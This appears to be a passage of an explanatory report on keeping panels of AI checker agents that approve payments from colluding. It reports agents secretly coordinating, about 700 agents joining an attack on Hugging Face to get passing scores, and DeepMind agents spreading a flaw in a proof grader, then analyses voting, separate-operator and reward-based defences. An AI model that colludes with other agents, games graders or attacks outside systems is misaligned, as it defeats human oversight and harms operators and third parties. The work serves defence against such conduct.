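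Without being told to collude, the pair gained some advantage in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence, because about half the models would show an increase by chance if the channel had no effect. The rating of the conversations rose by a full point in only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, each measure rose in 15 of the 19 models. On these figures, giving two checkers a private channel is much less dangerous than giving them a goal of their own.

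The agents' messages often did not match their actions. Some agents planned to collude but then made ordinary choices, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage with nothing suspicious in their messages. A company that reads its checkers' conversations would accuse the agents that only planned to collude and miss the ones that gained an advantage.

A coalition's success also depended on what its members controlled. In the hospital, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies usually got what they wanted, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed. On an invoice panel, a checker with a veto or the agent that distributes the evidence would have similar power.

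Most of these teams ran on a single model. The design also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

### Hundreds of agents

The largest known case of agents coordinating against their instructions took place at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running a test of hacking skill with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research studied what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives these figures:

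- About 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.
- About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

Many of the agents had received tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

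OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model and states that the models were running with reduced safeguards. In its technical report, OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

This test had no approval vote, so it can't show how often a 3-of-5 panel would fail. The 90% figure also overstates how willing agents in general are to join, because it covers only agents that had already spent at least four hours on a board devoted largely to cheating. METR had to rely on AI tools to read most of the material, and OpenAI set the scope of the investigation.

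The incident makes it hard to assume that colluding agents will each look after their own interests. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results so that the others could learn something. A safeguard that relies on self-interest might not have stopped them.

Google DeepMind published a different case in September. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded proofs and shared it through their common library. Within 27 minutes, false proofs covered all the remaining problems. Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated, but about a quarter opposed the cheating. According to The Indian Express, the objectors audited the false proofs, warned others, boycotted the work and lodged complaints, using the same open channels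 that had spread the cheat.

The agents who objected outnumbered those who cheated but couldn't stop them, because a single agent's proof was enough to close a problem. A vote would have changed that. If 14 of 100 agents will approve a false proof, a random panel of five contains three or more of them only 1.9% of the time. This calculation doesn't account for how the other 60 or so agents, who neither cheated nor objected, would have voted.

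How far cheating spreads also depends on the task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 44% of coding agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on one programming problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on another.

### How likely is a conspiracy?

In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler argued that people were too quick to assume that advanced AI systems would collude. In his view, collusion gets harder as the number of systems grows and as their knowledge, abilities and roles diverge. Developers can make it harder still by limiting what the systems remember and what they can tell one another.

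The case for using several agents is strongest when any one of them can expose a plot by the others. Suppose each of five checkers would join a plot with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, at least three will join 99% of the time, so the threshold alone gives almost no protection. If every checker that declines also reports the plot, the plot stays secret only when all five join, which happens 59% of the time. If 20 such checkers know about the plot, that falls to 12%.

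The usual reply is that the checkers may be copies. A checker that knows the other four have the same model, instructions and invoice can expect them to reach the same conclusion it does. It doesn't have to message the others and risk being reported. If one copy would join, probably all five would, and the 0.9 in the example then applies once to the whole panel instead of five times.

Some evidence supports this reply. Li and Hai found that repeated runs of one model gave nearly identical judgements, and Cahyono cites work by Aharon and colleagues in which models of the same family converged on the same choice more often when they couldn't communicate. But both findings concern ordinary choices where the models had nothing to hide, so they don't show that models able to coordinate would want to.

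DeepMind's swarm, however, is evidence that copies of one model can behave differently. Some agents cheated and others objected, although tbreak reports that all 100 ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. By then, the agents had probably worked on different problems and read different messages. Five checkers that start fresh with the same prompt have far fewer such differences.

The Hugging Face incident reversed most of Drexler's conditions, so it doesn't refute him either. Many of the agents had the same aim, one model directed most of the activity, and the message board gave them a common memory. But the incident does show that an operator can lose those conditions without noticing, since OpenAI had intended to keep its agents apart.

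The answer depends mostly on how the company builds the panel. Drexler's argument offers almost no reassurance about five copies with shared memory, but a fair amount about five different models that cast sealed votes and keep no memory of each case afterwards. None of these studies measured how often models collude in such a vote.

### Drawing the panel at random

A coalition needs to know that its members will sit together. If the gate draws five checkers from a pool of 100 only after it receives the invoice, 20 colluders get at least N seats with probability

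$$\sum_{k=N}^{5} \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{5-k}}{\binom{100}{5}}$$

This is 5.3% for N = 3 and 0.5% for N = 4. The colluders don't need N seats, however, because honest checkers make mistakes. The next table accounts for those mistakes. Its last column covers a pool of 100 copies of one model, with a 20% chance that the model colludes.

| Rule | Colluders hold N seats | Forged invoice paid, 20 of 100 collude | Forged invoice paid, 100 copies, 20% chance that all collude |
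|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 5.3% | 13% | 21% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.5% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.02% | 0.15% | 20% |

In both pools, an average of 20 agents collude. Drawing a panel at random helps only when the pool contains a mix of honest and dishonest agents. In a pool of copies, the agents are either all honest or all dishonest, so it makes no difference which ones are drawn.

The stricter rules also block more genuine invoices. If the 20 colluders reject every genuine invoice, 87% still pass under 3-of-5, but only 57% under 4-of-5.

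The proposer must not be able to predict or influence the draw, and a resubmitted invoice should go back to the same panel. If each resubmission went to a newly drawn panel, ten draws under 3-of-5 would give the colluders a 42% chance of getting three or more seats at least once.

If the company knows which agents belong together, it can do better than choosing checkers at random. Suppose the pool contains 20 agents from each of five suppliers, and all 20 from one supplier collude. Taking one checker from each supplier puts exactly one colluder on every panel. Forged invoices then pass 5.2% of the time under 3-of-5 and 0.4% under 4-of-5, compared with 13% and 2.2% for a random draw. A random draw is better only against groupings the company hasn't identified.

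### Separate operators

The gate can also require approvals from N different operators, however many checkers each one runs. Under that rule, Sky Mavis's four validators would have counted as one approval.

For this to work, the operators have to be separate in practice. Each needs its own administrator accounts, keys and process for installing updates, and none should have standing permission to sign for another. Emergency permissions should expire automatically, because people can forget to revoke them, as happened at Ronin.

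Few companies can manage this fully for ordinary invoices. A single IT department usually runs the proposer, the checkers and the gate, and its administrators can override any vote. Moving even one or two checkers to an outside firm would help. With N = 4 and only three checkers in house, an intruder in the company's systems couldn't release a payment unless an outside checker made a mistake or was also compromised. However, the outside firms would see the company's invoices, and with N = 4 any two of the five checkers could hold up its payments.

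Economists have studied the same arrangement in government. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) that splitting a regulator's powers between two agencies limits what either can offer a firm that wants to buy it off. These agencies respond to money, so the comparison fits software agents less closely.

### Rewarding justified dissent

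Jean Tirole, in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), considered an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The worker would pay the supervisor to hide certain evidence. Tirole proposed that the owner pay the supervisor more for the evidence than the worker can offer for silence.

Suppose a forged invoice is worth $20,000 and needs three dishonest approvals. The fraudster can pay each checker at most about $6,700 without losing money. If the company offers $7,000 for a proven report, buying three checkers' silence would cost at least $21,000, more than the invoice is worth. With N = 4, a reward of just over $5,000 is enough. The company must limit rewards to objections that a separate investigation confirms, or checkers will object to everything. It must also watch for staged frauds, in which someone submits a forged invoice so that a friend can report it and share the reward.

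An AI checker has no use for $7,000. Its nearest equivalent is the score that developers use in training or mention in its instructions. Badly chosen scores discourage dissent, as they did in the game by Luo and colleagues. An agent without evidence expected 10p points for accepting the work and 10(1 − p) for rejecting it, where p is the probability that the work is correct. At p = 0.87, that is 8.7 points for accepting and 1.3 for rejecting.

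Making false approvals cost more is the obvious repair. Luo and colleagues calculated how large the extra penalty λ has to be before an agent without evidence does better to reject, when right verdicts earn 1 and wrong ones cost 1:

$$\lambda > \frac{4p - 2}{1 - p}$$

Because 99% of invoices are genuine, a checker scored on whether its verdicts turn out right would learn to approve them unread unless a false approval were penalized 196 times as heavily as any other mistake. For p = 0.87, the ratio is about 11.

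Their own solution instead bases scoring on whether an agent has the evidence. An agent that has received the complete log gains a point for a correct verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict. An agent without the complete log loses a point for accepting the work and nothing for rejecting it, whether or not the work turns out to be correct.

After training on this score, the share of episodes in which both Qwen agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent. The untrained partner kept accepting as before. Under a 2-of-2 rule, one trained checker would have prevented most of the bad approvals, while under 3-of-5 the company would need to train at least three.

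This worked far better than Cahyono's penalties, which he introduced only after the habit had formed. But Luo and colleagues tested only one model, in the game it was trained on, with changes only to the wording and the message limit. Computing the score also requires an automatic way to tell whether the evidence arrived. The score rewards an agent for refusing to approve unread work, which isn't quite the same as reporting a colleague.

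### An approver of a different kind

The company can also require one approval from a checker that the others can't recruit. Suppose an invoice needs approval from three of five AI checkers and then from a person who telephones the supplier. This person wrongly approves 1% of forged invoices and wrongly rejects 1% of genuine ones. Three colluding AI checkers could get every forged invoice paid without the person's check, but only 1% of them with it. When all five AI checkers are honest, adding the person lowers the share of genuine invoices that pass only from 99.1% to 98.2%.

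Another language model is a weaker choice for this role. In Cahyono's experiment, newcomers from a different model family mostly picked up the habit while the reward continued. An ordinary program that compares the account number with the original contract doesn't remember earlier cases, receive rewards or read the other checkers' messages. It also costs almost nothing to run, whereas a company with 1,000 invoices a day would have to reserve phone calls to suppliers for large payments and new accounts.

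The person or program that checks the five agents' payment decisions can veto any payment. A rogue checker could block every payment, and a broken program would do the same by accident, so the company needs a second person or a spare program that can take over. The replacement has to repeat the check, because skipping it would leave the decision to the five agents.
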